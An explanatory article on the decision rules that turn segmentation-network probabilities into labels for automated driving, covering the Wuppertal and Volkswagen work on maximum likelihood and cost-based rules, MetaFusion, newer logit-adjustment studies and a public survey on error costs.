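# Hanno Gottschalk on decision rules that reduce overlooked pedestrians and rare classes under domain shift

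## How a decision rule turns probabilities into labels

Semantic segmentation assigns one class, such as road, person or building, to every pixel of an image. Automated cars use it to identify what is where in a camera picture. For each pixel, a neural network produces a probability for every class, and a separate step, the decision rule, turns those probabilities into one label. Nearly every system chooses the most probable class. Since 2019 the mathematician Hanno Gottschalk and several co-authors have studied other rules, which favour rare or vulnerable classes so that fewer people are overlooked.

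Gottschalk has been professor of mathematical modelling of industrial life cycles at TU Berlin since April 2023, according to MATH+'s *Hanno Gottschalk (TU Berlin) on Automated Driving Using AI*. He did the work on decision rules before that, at the University of Wuppertal, with Matthias Rottmann, the doctoral student Robin Chan, and Fabian Hüger and Peter Schlicht of Volkswagen. Volkswagen paid for part of it under a contract on "Maximum Likelihood and Cost-based Decision Rules in Semantic Segmentation". Chan (2022) acknowledges this contract and funding from the German economics ministry in *Detecting Anything Overlooked in Semantic Segmentation*.

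### Rare classes and missed people

The last layer of a segmentation network is usually a softmax, a function that turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The Wuppertal group treats these numbers as posteriors, where $p(k\mid x)$ is the probability that a pixel belongs to class $k$, given the image $x$. This interpretation is accurate only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The derivations below assume good calibration.

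Some classes are far more common than others. Volkswagen's DS20k dataset contains 20,000 labelled video frames of European traffic, including motorways and country roads. Its training data has about 13 million person pixels and 1.5 billion pixels of driveable surface (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019, *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation*). The public Cityscapes dataset shows only city streets, where people are plentiful, but road pixels still outnumber person pixels by roughly 25 to one (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019, *MetaFusion*).

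A network trained on such data absorbs the frequencies along with the shapes. Bayes' theorem shows where they enter:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid k)\,p(k)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(k)$ is the prior, the frequency of class $k$ before seeing the image, and $p(x\mid k)$ is the likelihood, which measures how typical the observed image is of class $k$. The likelihood determines the label when a pedestrian is in full view. But if the figure is small, dark or half-hidden, person and road have similar likelihoods, and the higher prior for road shifts the decision towards road.

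An overlooked pedestrian is a false negative, and a pedestrian predicted where there is none is a false positive. *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, 2019) defines both for segments, which are connected groups of pixels with the same class. A real segment counts as missed only if no prediction of its class overlaps it, and a predicted segment counts as false only if it overlaps no real segment of its class. This standard is lenient, because a pedestrian counts as detected if even one of their pixels is classified correctly.

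Counting pixels gives more detail than counting segments. Recall is the share of a class's pixels that the network labels correctly, and precision is the share of the pixels it assigns to that class that actually belong to it. If an image contains 100 person pixels and the network marks 80 pixels as person, 60 of them correctly, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. A third measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the 60 correct pixels by the 120 that are person in the truth, the prediction or both, which gives 50%. Researchers usually average IoU over all classes and rank networks by this mean IoU.

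### Choosing the class with the lowest expected cost

Write $c(k',k)$ for the confusion cost, a number for how bad it is to predict class $k'$ when class $k$ is true. Correct predictions cost nothing. All the numbers together form the cost matrix, which for the twelve classes of DS20k has 132 entries to fill in. Nobody knows the true class of a pixel at the moment of decision, but the posteriors allow an average over the possibilities, and the general rule picks the class for which this average is lowest:

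$$\hat{k}(x)=\underset{k'}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{k} c(k',k)\,p(k\mid x)$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives this principle as the optimal way to make predictions with any classifier that supplies class probabilities, not just image classifiers.

*What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an image patch that is either street or dog. The network assigns a probability of 60% to street and 40% to dog. Mistaking a dog for street costs 2, and mistaking street for a dog costs 1. Predicting "street" therefore has an expected cost of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, while predicting "dog" has an expected cost of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The rule selects "dog" because its expected cost is lower, even though street is more probable. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so multiplying both by ten would not change the result. Here, the two-to-one ratio lowers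 the probability needed to predict "dog" from one half to one third.

Suppose every confusion has the same cost $\lambda$. The expected cost of predicting $k'$ is then $\lambda$ times the total probability of all the other classes, or $\lambda\,(1-p(k'\mid x))$, which is smallest for the class with the highest posterior. Equal costs therefore give the usual rule, which the group calls the Bayes rule (a different thing from Bayes' theorem above) and machine-learning texts mostly call argmax or MAP. *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that a developer who never thinks about confusion costs has still set them, with the same cost for mistaking a person for road as for mistaking a building for a tree.

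Another choice is to make mistakes about rare classes expensive. Let the cost of a confusion be $\lambda/p(k)$, where $k$ is the true class, so that overlooking something costs more the rarer it is. The expected cost of predicting $k'$ becomes

$$\sum_{k\neq k'}\frac{\lambda}{p(k)}\,p(k\mid x)=\lambda\left(\sum_{\text{all }k}\frac{p(k\mid x)}{p(k)}-\frac{p(k'\mid x)}{p(k')}\right)$$

Only the last term on the right depends on the prediction $k'$, and the cost is lowest when that term is largest. The rule therefore divides each class's posterior by its prior and picks the class with the highest result. By Bayes' theorem, this quotient equals $p(x\mid k')/p(x)$. Since $p(x)$ is the same for all classes, the rule picks the class under which the observed image is most likely, which is why it is called the maximum likelihood rule.

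The pixel counts from DS20k show how strong the correction is. Suppose only person and driveable surface are in contention for a pixel, and let $q$ be the posterior for person. Person wins when

$$\frac{q}{13\text{ million}}>\frac{1-q}{1.5\text{ billion}}$$

The counts can stand in for the priors because the total number of pixels cancels. The rule labels a pixel as person once $q$, the network's probability for person, passes about 0.86%. A pixel that the network rates as 99% road and 1% person is therefore labelled person, while the Bayes rule would require a probability of 50%.

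The rule treats a missed person pixel as 115 times as bad as a missed road pixel. That number is the ratio of two pixel counts, not a judgement about road safety by anyone in Wuppertal or at Volkswagen, and it would have been lower if the camera cars had spent more time in towns. In Cityscapes the ratio is 25 to one, which puts the threshold for person at 3.8%. Rarity is also a poor measure of importance. Walls, fences and poles are about as rare in Cityscapes as persons are, and Chan reports that the group therefore used coarser categories there to avoid favouring static objects over people. The rule is attractive because no one has to choose 132 penalties by hand, which is harder than it looks, but it still sets those penalties implicitly from the pixel counts.

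If the posteriors are correct, the Bayes rule minimises the expected number of wrong pixels. The maximum likelihood rule weights each error by the inverse frequency of the pixel's true class, which cancels the effect of class frequency. It therefore minimises the sum of the error rates of the individual classes, which is the same as maximising recall averaged over classes. This average hardly reflects precision. A road pixel mislabelled as person barely lowers the recall for road, because there are so many road pixels, but it can considerably lower the precision for persons. The theory therefore predicts more false alarms, and the experiments confirm this.

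The January 2019 paper by Chan and colleagues misprints the cost function, putting the prior of the *predicted* class in the denominator instead of the prior of the true class. Taken literally, this heavily penalizes predicting rare classes. In the contest above, a pixel would be labelled person only if its posterior for that class exceeded 99.1%. The decision rule in the same paper, posterior divided by prior, is correct and fits the reported results, in which more persons were found. The later derivations by Chan and colleagues, in the paper on the ethical dilemma, and by Rottmann and colleagues correctly use the prior of the true class.

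### A prior for every position in the image

So far each class has had one prior for the whole image. For persons in DS20k this global prior is 0.0022, meaning 0.22% of training pixels belong to a person. But in pictures taken from a car, people are more likely to appear in some places than in others. None appear near the top of the training images, so a network may learn to give them a low probability there. This is a mistake when the street climbs a hill and people appear higher in the image.

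Chan and colleagues therefore estimated a separate prior for each class at every pixel position, as the fraction of training images in which that pixel belongs to the class. The raw map shows traces of individual training scenes, so they smoothed it with a Gaussian filter, a weighted average over neighbouring positions, with a width of 80 pixels in images of 640 by 480. They also set a floor of 0.00001 under every prior to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing by this floor multiplies a posterior by 100,000, so the rule can choose a class that almost never appears at a position in the training data even when its posterior there is very low. Chan and colleagues saw this with pavement and traffic islands, which have tiny priors in the upper part of the image and were falsely predicted at scattered pixels there.

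Dividing by a position-specific prior corrects a bias only if the network's predictions depend on position in the image. One could reasonably object that in principle they cannot, because a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position. Gottschalk and his coauthors respond that a single output pixel of their network depends on up to two thirds of the input image. For almost every pixel, that area extends past the image border, which provides information about the pixel's position.

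To support this, they cropped an image so that a person stood in a region where the training data have fewer persons and more information signs than average. With global priors the person was labeled as an information sign, and with position-specific priors almost all of the person was labeled correctly. Because this is a single image made to provoke the error, it shows little more than that the choice of prior can matter.

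The group had grown less sure by the 2020 conference version, which Chan reprints. They note there that pixels near the centre of the input area contribute most to the output, so the effective area is only a fraction of the theoretical one. They suggest that averaging the priors over shifted positions could suit convolutional networks better, and concede that the main difficulty is finding the "right" priors. In a direct comparison of the two kinds of prior, using global priors found somewhat more of the people, but with lower precision.

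### Why change the rule and not the training

Two familiar methods address rare classes before or during training. Resampling shows the network more examples of rare classes or fewer of common ones. Reweighting changes the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that errors on rare classes count for more.

Resampling suits whole-image classification much better than street scenes. Duplicating a frame that contains a pedestrian also duplicates the surrounding road, sky and buildings, so the class proportions barely change. Discarding frames has the same problem and wastes labelled data. Reweighting is easier to apply and works up to a point. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of SegNet, an earlier segmentation network, weighted each class by its inverse frequency and saw class-averaged accuracy rise sharply and mean IoU rise slightly, while the overall share of correct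 pixels fell. The group objects that a reweighted loss biases the softmax output, so it no longer estimates the posteriors for the traffic the camera recorded. The weights also need careful tuning, and each new setting requires retraining.

Volkswagen had its own reason to avoid reweighting. It had collected DS20k to cover everyday traffic with as little bias as possible, and the researchers did not want to undo that. Changing the decision rule leaves both the data and the network as they are. Both rules can also be applied to the same probabilities from a single run of the network, and where the two labelled images differ, a person may have been overlooked. These are good practical arguments, but they don't show that changing the rule works better than reweighting, because the January experiments compare two rules on one trained network and include no network trained with a different loss.

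The group took both cost functions, the equal one and the one with inverse priors, from a 1996 German statistics textbook by Fahrmeir, Hamerle and Häussler, and cites studies of heart disease as the motivation. Most people do not have the disease, so the Bayes rule tends to declare patients healthy. The maximum likelihood rule misdiagnoses more people in total but far fewer of those who are ill. Elkan had already proved, for two classes, how to change the proportion of examples in a training set so that a standard learner makes the best decisions under unequal costs. On that view, resampling the training set and moving the decision threshold achieve the same result.

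The direct predecessor for deep networks is the work of Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*. They divided the outputs of image classifiers by the class priors, which they called thresholding, and credited the idea to earlier work showing that neural networks estimate posteriors. On artificially unbalanced versions of standard image collections, thresholding raised the share of correctly classified images, especially when combined with oversampling (duplicating examples of the rare classes). However, their test sets contained every class equally often, which is the situation that dividing by the training priors corrects for, whereas classes in street scenes occur with unequal frequency.

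Oversampling came out best in almost every case by their main measure, which scores how well a classifier separates one class from the rest across all possible thresholds. Thresholding cannot improve that score. As Buda and colleagues point out, multiplying a class's output by a constant doesn't change the ranking of the examples. It only moves the operating point, the balance of misses and false alarms at which the system runs. This applies only to a single prior per class. Position-specific priors multiply by a different number at each pixel, so they can reorder pixels from different parts of the image, which helps or hurts depending on whether the network had learned those priors. But at any one position, dividing by the prior only lowers the probability required for the label "person". If the network gives a hidden pedestrian no higher a probability of being a person than it gives empty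 road at the same spot, no threshold can detect the pedestrian without also flagging the road.

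## Experiments on street scenes: fewer missed people, more false alarms

The number of extra people the maximum likelihood rule finds depends on how often the network gives a hidden pedestrian a small but noticeable probability of being a person, and the number of extra false alarms depends on how often it does the same for a bush or a litter bin.

### The Volkswagen test

Chan and colleagues made the first measurement in January 2019. They trained a Full-Resolution Residual Network on 19,800 images from Volkswagen's DS20k and tested it on 200 others. To steady the probabilities, they ran the network ten times on each image, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and averaged the outputs. They then applied the Bayes rule and the maximum likelihood rule (with position-specific priors) to the same averages. Before counting, they discarded segments of fewer than ten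 pixels and joined segments of the same class that were less than ten pixels apart.

The two rules gave the same label for most pixels and differed mainly along the outlines of objects, where the maximum likelihood rule favors the rarer class and so makes the predicted people slightly larger. But it also detected people the Bayes rule had missed altogether. The share of real person segments without a single correct pixel fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Average recall for persons rose from 48.1% to 73.1%, while average precision fell from 61.1% to 37.4%. The test images contained 368 real person segments, while the Bayes rule predicted 289 and the maximum likelihood rule 857.

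The recall figures are averages over segments, so a distant child counts as much as an adult in front of the bumper. Overlooked segments count as zero, so average coverage was higher among the segments that were found, at about 75% for the Bayes rule and 88% for the maximum likelihood rule. The gain is much smaller when measured by pixels. In the revised version of the study that Chan reprints, the Bayes rule labels 92.7% of all person pixels correctly, and the maximum likelihood rule 94.0%. Most of these pixels belong to people close to the camera, whom the network rarely misses. The additional people that the maximum likelihood rule finds are mostly small in the picture.

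According to the January paper's abstract, the new rule cut the non-detection of persons by 61%, but a fall from 0.36 to 0.17 is a cut of about 53%. Chan later reported 125 overlooked segments under the Bayes rule and 55 under the maximum likelihood rule, a cut of 56%. The safest conclusion is that the rule roughly halved the number of overlooked person segments.

The maximum likelihood rule predicted 568 more person segments and overlooked 70 fewer real ones. That is about eight extra predictions for each additional real segment it found, though some of the extra predictions were correct. The pattern was the same for information signs, the other rare class in the study, where average recall rose from 33.6% to 57.0% and precision fell from 67.6% to 36.9%. Mean IoU over all twelve classes fell from 68.8% to 63.6%.

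The effect is large, but the test was small, with one network and no repeated training runs. The definition of detection also favours the new rule somewhat. A person counts as detected if a single pixel is correct, and the rule enlarges the segments of people already found, so a segment that spills onto an overlooked neighbour can make that neighbour count as detected too. Chan and colleagues concluded that the false alarms made the rule too unreliable to use by itself, and proposed finding a way to combine the two labelled images.

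### MetaFusion: filtering the extra detections

The group already had a tool for recognising false segments, MetaSeg, which Rottmann, Gottschalk and co-authors introduced in 2018. MetaSeg is a second, much simpler classifier that estimates whether each segment a network has predicted overlaps a real object of that class. Its inputs describe how uncertain the network was across the segment and how ragged the segment's outline is, since false segments tend to have more ragged ones. Rottmann and colleagues report that MetaSeg reached an AUROC of up to 87.7% on Cityscapes. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real segment above a randomly chosen false one. Using the network's average uncertainty alone gave about ten points less.

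MetaFusion applies a modified MetaSeg to the extra detections of the maximum likelihood rule. Chan and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Label the image with both rules. Pick out every segment that the maximum likelihood rule labels as human and that touches no human segment under the Bayes rule.
2. Compute 56 numbers for each of these candidates, including its position, the classes of the pixels around it, and the network's uncertainty inside it and along its edge.
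3. Let gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it) judge whether the candidate overlaps a real person.
4. Keep the candidates that the trees accept, and give all other pixels in the image their Bayes label.

Two of the uncertainty measures are entropy and probability margin. With $n$ classes and prior-adjusted probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, of which $p_{(1)}$ is the largest and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest, they are

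$$E=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{k}p_k\log p_k,\qquad M=1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}$$

Entropy and the margin are both zero when one class has all the probability. Entropy reaches one when all classes are equally likely, and the margin reaches one when the top two are tied. MetaFusion averages these values over the segment.

The first step relies on every Bayes segment of the rarest class lying inside a maximum likelihood segment. With one prior per class, this always holds, because a class with the highest posterior and the lowest prior also has the highest ratio of posterior to prior. With position-specific priors, people may not be the rarest class at every pixel, so the pattern is observed but not guaranteed. A person the Bayes rule has already found keeps the tighter Bayes outline, which removes the enlargement seen in the Volkswagen test.

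After trying the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Chan and colleagues tested MetaFusion on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. They used two pretrained DeepLabV3+ networks, one built on the lightweight MobileNetV2 and the other on the larger, more accurate Xception65. They combined pedestrians and riders into one class, "human", and again counted any overlap as a detection.

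To compare rules, the group calculated how many additional false positives each rule produces for every false negative it removes, relative to the Bayes rule:

$$\Delta=\frac{FP-FP_{\text{Bayes}}}{FN_{\text{Bayes}}-FN}$$

With MobileNetV2, the Bayes rule made 865 false positives and 839 false negatives. The maximum likelihood rule made 4,885 false positives and 476 false negatives, so it added $(4885-865)/(839-476)=11.07$ false positives for each false negative it avoided. MetaFusion made 1,606 false positives and 553 false negatives, which reduced that ratio to $(1606-865)/(839-553)=2.59$. It kept 286 of the 363 segments that the maximum likelihood rule recovered and discarded about two thirds of that rule's false positives. Mean IoU was 68.4% with the Bayes rule, 60.0% with the maximum likelihood rule and 68.0% with MetaFusion.

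### A fairer comparison

The improvement from 11.07 to 2.59 flatters MetaFusion, because the full maximum likelihood rule is a weak opponent. A developer who wants fewer false alarms can simply correct for the priors less strongly. Chan and colleagues tested this as well, replacing each prior with a mixture of the prior and one:

$$p_\alpha(k)=(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,p(k)$$

At $\alpha=0$ every class has the same divisor, which gives the Bayes rule, and $\alpha=1$ gives the maximum likelihood rule. For values in between, every divisor is at least $1-\alpha$, so the rule multiplies a posterior by at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 10 at $\alpha=0.9$ and 100 at $\alpha=0.99$.

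Suppose road has a prior of 0.4 and person a prior of 0.016, matching the 25-to-one ratio in Cityscapes. At $\alpha=0.9$ the divisors are 0.46 and 0.114, a ratio of only four to one. The rule then labels a pixel as person when the network gives that class a probability of at least about 20%, compared with 3.8% under the full maximum likelihood rule and 50% under the Bayes rule.

| Rule | False positives / false negatives, MobileNetV2 | Exchange rate | False positives / false negatives, Xception65 | Exchange rate |
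|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 865 / 839 | – | 774 / 679 | – |
| Interpolated, α = 0.9 | 1,644 / 631 | 3.74 | 1,314 / 530 | 3.62 |
| Interpolated, α = 0.99 | 2,827 / 496 | 5.72 | 2,068 / 433 | 5.26 |
| Interpolated, α = 0.995 | 3,155 / 485 | 6.47 | 2,219 / 425 | 5.69 |
| Maximum likelihood (α = 1) | 4,885 / 476 | 11.07 | 3,003 / 421 | 8.64 |
| MetaFusion, α = 0.99 | 1,247 / 611 | 1.68 | 1,103 / 549 | 2.53 |
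| MetaFusion, α = 1 | 1,606 / 553 | 2.59 | 1,272 / 508 | 2.91 |

Much of the full rule's poor trade-off between false positives and recovered segments comes from the last step. With MobileNetV2, going from $\alpha=0.995$ to $\alpha=1$ removes the cap and adds 1,730 false positives but recovers only nine more segments, or about 190 false positives for each.

Comparing rules with similar numbers of false positives is a better test of the filter. At $\alpha=0.9$ the interpolated rule makes 1,644 false positives, slightly more than MetaFusion's 1,606, but MetaFusion misses 78 fewer human segments (553 against 631). This gain is much smaller than the one seen in the comparison with the full maximum likelihood rule. The filter also works on the candidates of an interpolated rule, and with MobileNetV2 its best exchange rate, 1.68, comes from $\alpha=0.99$.

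Because a filter can only remove detections, MetaFusion can't recover people the maximum likelihood rule missed, and it wrongly discards 77 of the segments that rule recovered. Getting below MetaFusion's 553 misses requires an unfiltered rule. In these results, the interpolated rule at $\alpha=0.99$ does so with the smallest increase in false positives. It misses 57 fewer segments than MetaFusion but makes 1,221 more false positives, about 21 for each segment recovered. MetaFusion is therefore the better choice unless an overlooked person counts as more than about 21 false alarms. Giving a human life that much weight is not unreasonable, but a car that braked for every false alarm would be hard to use. Even the full maximum likelihood rule leaves 476 of the original 839 misses.

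### Limits of the filter

MetaFusion helps less with the better network. With Xception65 it makes 1,272 false positives and misses 508 segments, compared with 1,314 and 530 for the interpolated rule at $\alpha=0.9$. At similar false-positive counts, it therefore misses 22 fewer segments, compared with 78 fewer for the weaker network. When Chan and colleagues applied the filter to the candidates from $\alpha=0.9$, the result was worse than with no filter, with an exchange rate of 4.32 instead of 3.62. They attribute this to Xception65 giving its top-ranked class a higher probability, so that the two rules disagree less often and the trees have fewer examples to learn from. Below $\alpha=0.9$ there were too few candidates to train the filter with either network.

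Chan's pixel counts show the same pattern. With MobileNetV2, the maximum likelihood rule raised recall for humans by 8.4 percentage points and lowered precision by 13. With Xception65, it raised recall by 5 points and lowered precision by 15.9. Chan suggests that the rule may suit weak networks better, which would be a drawback in future cars with stronger networks.

None of the alternatives to the Bayes rule reduces the total number of errors on people. Counting missed people and false alarms equally, the Bayes rule makes 1,704 errors with MobileNetV2 and 1,453 with Xception65. MetaFusion's lowest totals are 1,839 and 1,652. The case for MetaFusion depends on how much worse a missed person is than a false alarm.

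The filter also needs its own labelled images. Chan and colleagues trained and tested the trees on the Cityscapes validation images, dividing the data into five parts so that they never tested a tree on examples used to train it. The filter therefore learned to recognize false alarms from the same kind of images they tested it on.

The filter's most important input, by a wide margin, was whether the neighbouring pixels belonged to a bicycle. This makes sense, because a shape beside a bicycle is often its rider. But the cue doesn't help with a pedestrian who steps out alone between parked cars, and since the results group pedestrians with riders, they don't show how much of the gain comes from each. The second most important input was position. The position-specific priors create many false segments near the edges of the image, so part of the filter's work is to remove errors introduced by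 the decision rule itself.

### Recovering lost objects in video

A later study from Wuppertal, *False Negative Reduction in Video Instance Segmentation using Uncertainty Estimates* (Maag, 2021), looked for missed objects without changing the decision rule. It relied on a car's camera seeing the same pedestrian many times. If a tracked object suddenly disappears, the method copies its last outline to where its earlier movement would have taken it, for up to ten frames, or one second. A MetaSeg-type filter then removes doubtful objects. An earlier paper with Gottschalk and Volkswagen researchers, *Improving Video Instance Segmentation by Light-weight Temporal Uncertainty Estimates* (Maag, Hüger and colleagues, 2020), had tested such a filter by itself. It cut false positives by up to 44% without missing more objects.

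Maag compared the full method with the usual practice of discarding detections below a confidence score, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off over all thresholds. On the KITTI street scenes, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, the area rose from 78.6% to 81.4% with the lighter of two networks and from 91.2% to 92.4% with the stronger one. On a second dataset of pedestrian areas, the stronger network did slightly worse with the new method at four of six overlap thresholds. The method cannot recover someone the network has never detected, and Maag excluded such objects from the evaluation, along with the frames before an object's first detection. With the lighter network, this removed up to 17.6% of the real objects. The gains therefore apply to people whom the network detects in some frames and misses in others, whereas the maximum likelihood rule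 can also recover a person from a single image.

### Tests on newer networks

All the decision-rule results above come from networks designed between 2016 and 2018. Researchers have since tested similar corrections on newer networks, usually under the name logit adjustment. They subtract the logarithm of the prior from the network's raw scores, which has the same effect as dividing probabilities by priors because the softmax function exponentiates the scores.

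Yavari and Moallem (2026), in *Neural Prior Estimation*, trained a small add-on to estimate this correction from the network's internal features, leaving the segmentation network unchanged. They tested it on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with 150 classes. With Swin-T, a transformer network, the simpler version of the correction at full strength raised class-averaged recall from 56.0% to 66.5% but lowered mean IoU from 44.4% to 33.9%. At a tenth of that strength, recall was 58.0% and mean IoU was 44.7%, both slightly higher than without the correction. The older DeepLabV3 gave similar results.

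This result repeats the Wuppertal trade-off on a newer architecture with many more classes. The comparison is loose, however, because the learned correction has its own numerical scale. Full strength here is therefore not exactly the maximum likelihood rule, and some of the collapse may come from a correction that was too large. With a more complex version of the add-on, full strength reduced even the recall of Swin-T, to 32.5%.

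Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to automated driving in *Balanced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation*. They used a transformer network trained on labelled scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and unlabelled Cityscapes photographs. Their correction adjusts each class according to the typical size of its raw scores, without using class frequencies. Applied after training, it raised class-averaged recall on Cityscapes from 77.8% to 80.3% and mean IoU from 68.3% to 69.2%. They too found that a weak correction was best for mean IoU, while recall kept rising up to full strength.

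The person class gained little from this, so an improvement averaged over classes can do almost nothing for pedestrians. Li and colleagues report per-class results only for their complete method, which also builds the correction into training. With it, recall for persons rose from 84.2% to 85.7% and their IoU fell from 72.2% to 71.4%, whereas recall for pavements rose from 74.8% to 86.7%.

Outside image analysis, *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares six ways of training models that identify cell types. Logit adjustment improved recall for rare types but had the lowest precision of the six. Two other training losses designed for rare classes improved both recall and precision. This suggests that a network trained with a different loss might also outperform the maximum likelihood rule, a comparison the Volkswagen test did not include. The question is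 still open for street scenes, since neither Yavari and Moallem nor Li and colleagues counted how many people their networks overlooked completely.

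## Choosing the operating point: cost matrices and a public survey

MetaFusion and the interpolated rules offer a range of operating points, but someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid overlooking one person. Chan, Gottschalk and their co-authors studied this question with Radin Dardashti, a philosopher of science at Wuppertal. In 2019 they tested cost matrices they had written themselves, and later collected costs from the public.

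### The default is also a choice

Keeping the Bayes rule is also a decision about how to weigh mistakes, since it treats them all as equally serious. Chan and colleagues call this valuation "robotistic" and argue that it conflicts with common sense, because an unnecessary emergency stop does much less harm than running someone over.

Chan and colleagues argue that most deadly accidents with self-driving cars had to do with what the car failed to perceive, while most of the ethical debate had assumed that the car knows what is in front of it and only has to decide what to do. Better networks would change the error rates but would still need a decision rule.

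The mathematical part of this argument is hard to dispute, but the ethical conclusion also assumes that the label affects how the car drives. If the path-planning software uses the probabilities directly, or relies on the radar over the camera, the cost matrix doesn't reflect the consequences of errors on the road. Even then, someone must still decide how probable a person has to be before the car brakes.

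Ethical theory doesn't specify the values in the cost matrix. A German government commission demanded in 2017 that the protection of individuals take precedence over all utilitarian considerations. Chan and colleagues suggest that a strict reading might forbid ever mistaking a human for something else. Applying that rule literally would be useless because a softmax gives every class a probability above zero, so an infinite cost for missing a human would cause every pixel to be labeled human. A consequentialist would instead compare the results of different cost matrices, and a third option is to ask people what they think.

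### Three hand-made matrices

Chan and colleagues applied three cost matrices to the same DeepLabV3+ network on Cityscapes to see how much the choice of matrix matters. They sorted the classes into six groups: road; other flat surfaces; static objects such as buildings; signs and lights; humans; and "dynamic" objects such as vehicles. The robotistic matrix has equal costs throughout.

The "altruistic" matrix is designed to protect everyone in traffic, and people most of all. It assigns a cost of 1,000 to mistaking a human for road and a cost of 1 to the reverse. If a pixel could only be one of those two classes, it is labeled human once the probability of human exceeds 0.1%. The "egoistic" matrix is designed to protect only the people inside the car, for whom hitting a wall is more dangerous than hitting a pedestrian. It assigns a cost of 1,000 to mistaking a static object for a human and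 a cost of 1 to the reverse, so a pixel that could be either needs a 99.9% probability of being human to be labeled human.

The group measured the results separately for the street region, where road is the most frequent class, and for the pavement region beside it.

| Cost matrix | Person recall, street | Person precision, street | Person recall, pavement | Person precision, pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
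| Robotistic (Bayes) | 94.98% | 89.87% | 93.93% | 88.36% |
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 99.86% | 39.42% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 54.81% | 95.07% |

In the street region, the altruistic matrix cuts the share of missed person pixels from about 5% to 0.2%. But for every 100 real person pixels, the number of false ones rises from about 11 to 143. Recovering many of the missed pixels is also less urgent than it sounds, because the network had mainly missed small parts of people half-hidden behind cars or corners. The egoistic matrix has the opposite effect and makes the network overpredict buildings. Its recall for buildings in the street region is 99.93%, with a precision of 15.15%.

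Chan and colleagues describe the altruistic and egoistic matrices as *ad hoc* and recommend none of the three. The experiment shows that the cost matrix can drastically change a good network's output, but it doesn't help much with finding a sensible setting because both new matrices are too extreme.

### Asking the public

Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people gave 5,045 answers in an online survey about these costs. Each question showed a Cityscapes street scene with one object highlighted. Respondents rated how serious it would be to mistake that object for each of the other five groups, on a scale from 1 to 1,000,000 in powers of ten. A rating of 1 meant the mistake was no worse than confusing a car with a bus, and 1,000,000 meant it was fatal. The survey randomly assigned each respondent to imagine being either a passenger in the self-driving car or someone outside it.

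The outside group gave much higher costs for overlooking people than the passenger group did. On average, it put the cost of mistaking a human for road at about 324,000 (10^5.51), compared with 55,000 among passengers. Women gave 447,000 and men 40,000.

To test whether such differences could be due to chance, Chan and colleagues calculated an F-statistic, which divides the variance between two groups by the variance within them. They then shuffled the group labels a million times and counted how often the shuffled data gave a larger value. It did so in 0.52% of shuffles when they compared the passenger view with the outside view, and in none when they compared women with men. These p-values are probably too low because Chan and colleagues seem to have shuffled individual answers. The average respondent gave almost ten answers, and answers from the same person tend to be similar.

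All the groups rejected the equal costs of the robotistic matrix, and they differed more from it than from one another. On the measure Chan and colleagues used, the average of all respondents differed from equal costs by 14.4, while the two perspectives differed by 4.0 and the two genders by 3.7.

### Higher costs, more missed people

Chan and colleagues then put each group's average matrix into the decision rule and ran it on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, with a stronger DeepLabV3+ network from Nvidia. They counted the people overlooked within 46.5 metres and within 20.6 metres of the car, which they took as the braking distances at 50 km/h and 30 km/h. A person counted as detected only if the network labelled more than half of their pixels correctly. This is much stricter than the single-pixel standard in the MetaFusion tests, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

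| Source of the costs | Missed within 46.5 m | Missed within 20.6 m | Human recall | Human precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs (Bayes) | 745 | 90 | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| Passenger view | 534 | 77 | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| Men | 550 | 79 | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Women | 599 | 81 | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Outside view | 607 | 82 | 93.7% | 86.2% |

Every group's cost matrix led to fewer missed people than the Bayes rule, but the groups' results were in the reverse of the order their answers suggest. The outside group considered overlooking a human about six times as serious as the passenger group did, yet its matrix led to 73 more missed people within the longer distance.

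This is because only relative costs matter. The outside group set higher costs both for overlooking humans, in the matrix's column for humans, and for wrongly predicting "human", in the row for humans. The column costs push the rule towards predicting "human", and the row costs push it away.

The effect is visible in pixels that could be either a human or a vehicle. In the passenger group's matrix, confusing the two costs about 1,500 in either direction, so the rule chooses "human" above a probability of 50%, as the Bayes rule would. In the outside group's matrix, mistaking a vehicle for a human costs about 3,160 and the reverse costs 1,380, which raises the threshold to 3,160/(3,160 + 1,380), or about 70%. The threshold is 54% for men and 62% for women, so the four groups rank in the same order by threshold as by number of missed people. The thresholds plausibly explain that order, since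 people in street scenes often stand beside cars or ride bicycles, but four overlapping groups can't prove it. The gain over the Bayes rule must come from other pairs of classes. Between humans and static objects, for example, the threshold for "human" is only 26% with the passenger group's costs and 28% with the outside group's.

Adding up costs over six groups can also produce a label that nobody wanted. If the network rates a pixel as 70% road and 30% human, the passenger group's average costs give an expected cost of about 16,500 for predicting road, 3,700 for human, and 1,600 for sign, so the rule labels the pixel as a sign. Respondents had judged each confusion separately, and the survey did not show them what labels the combined costs would produce.

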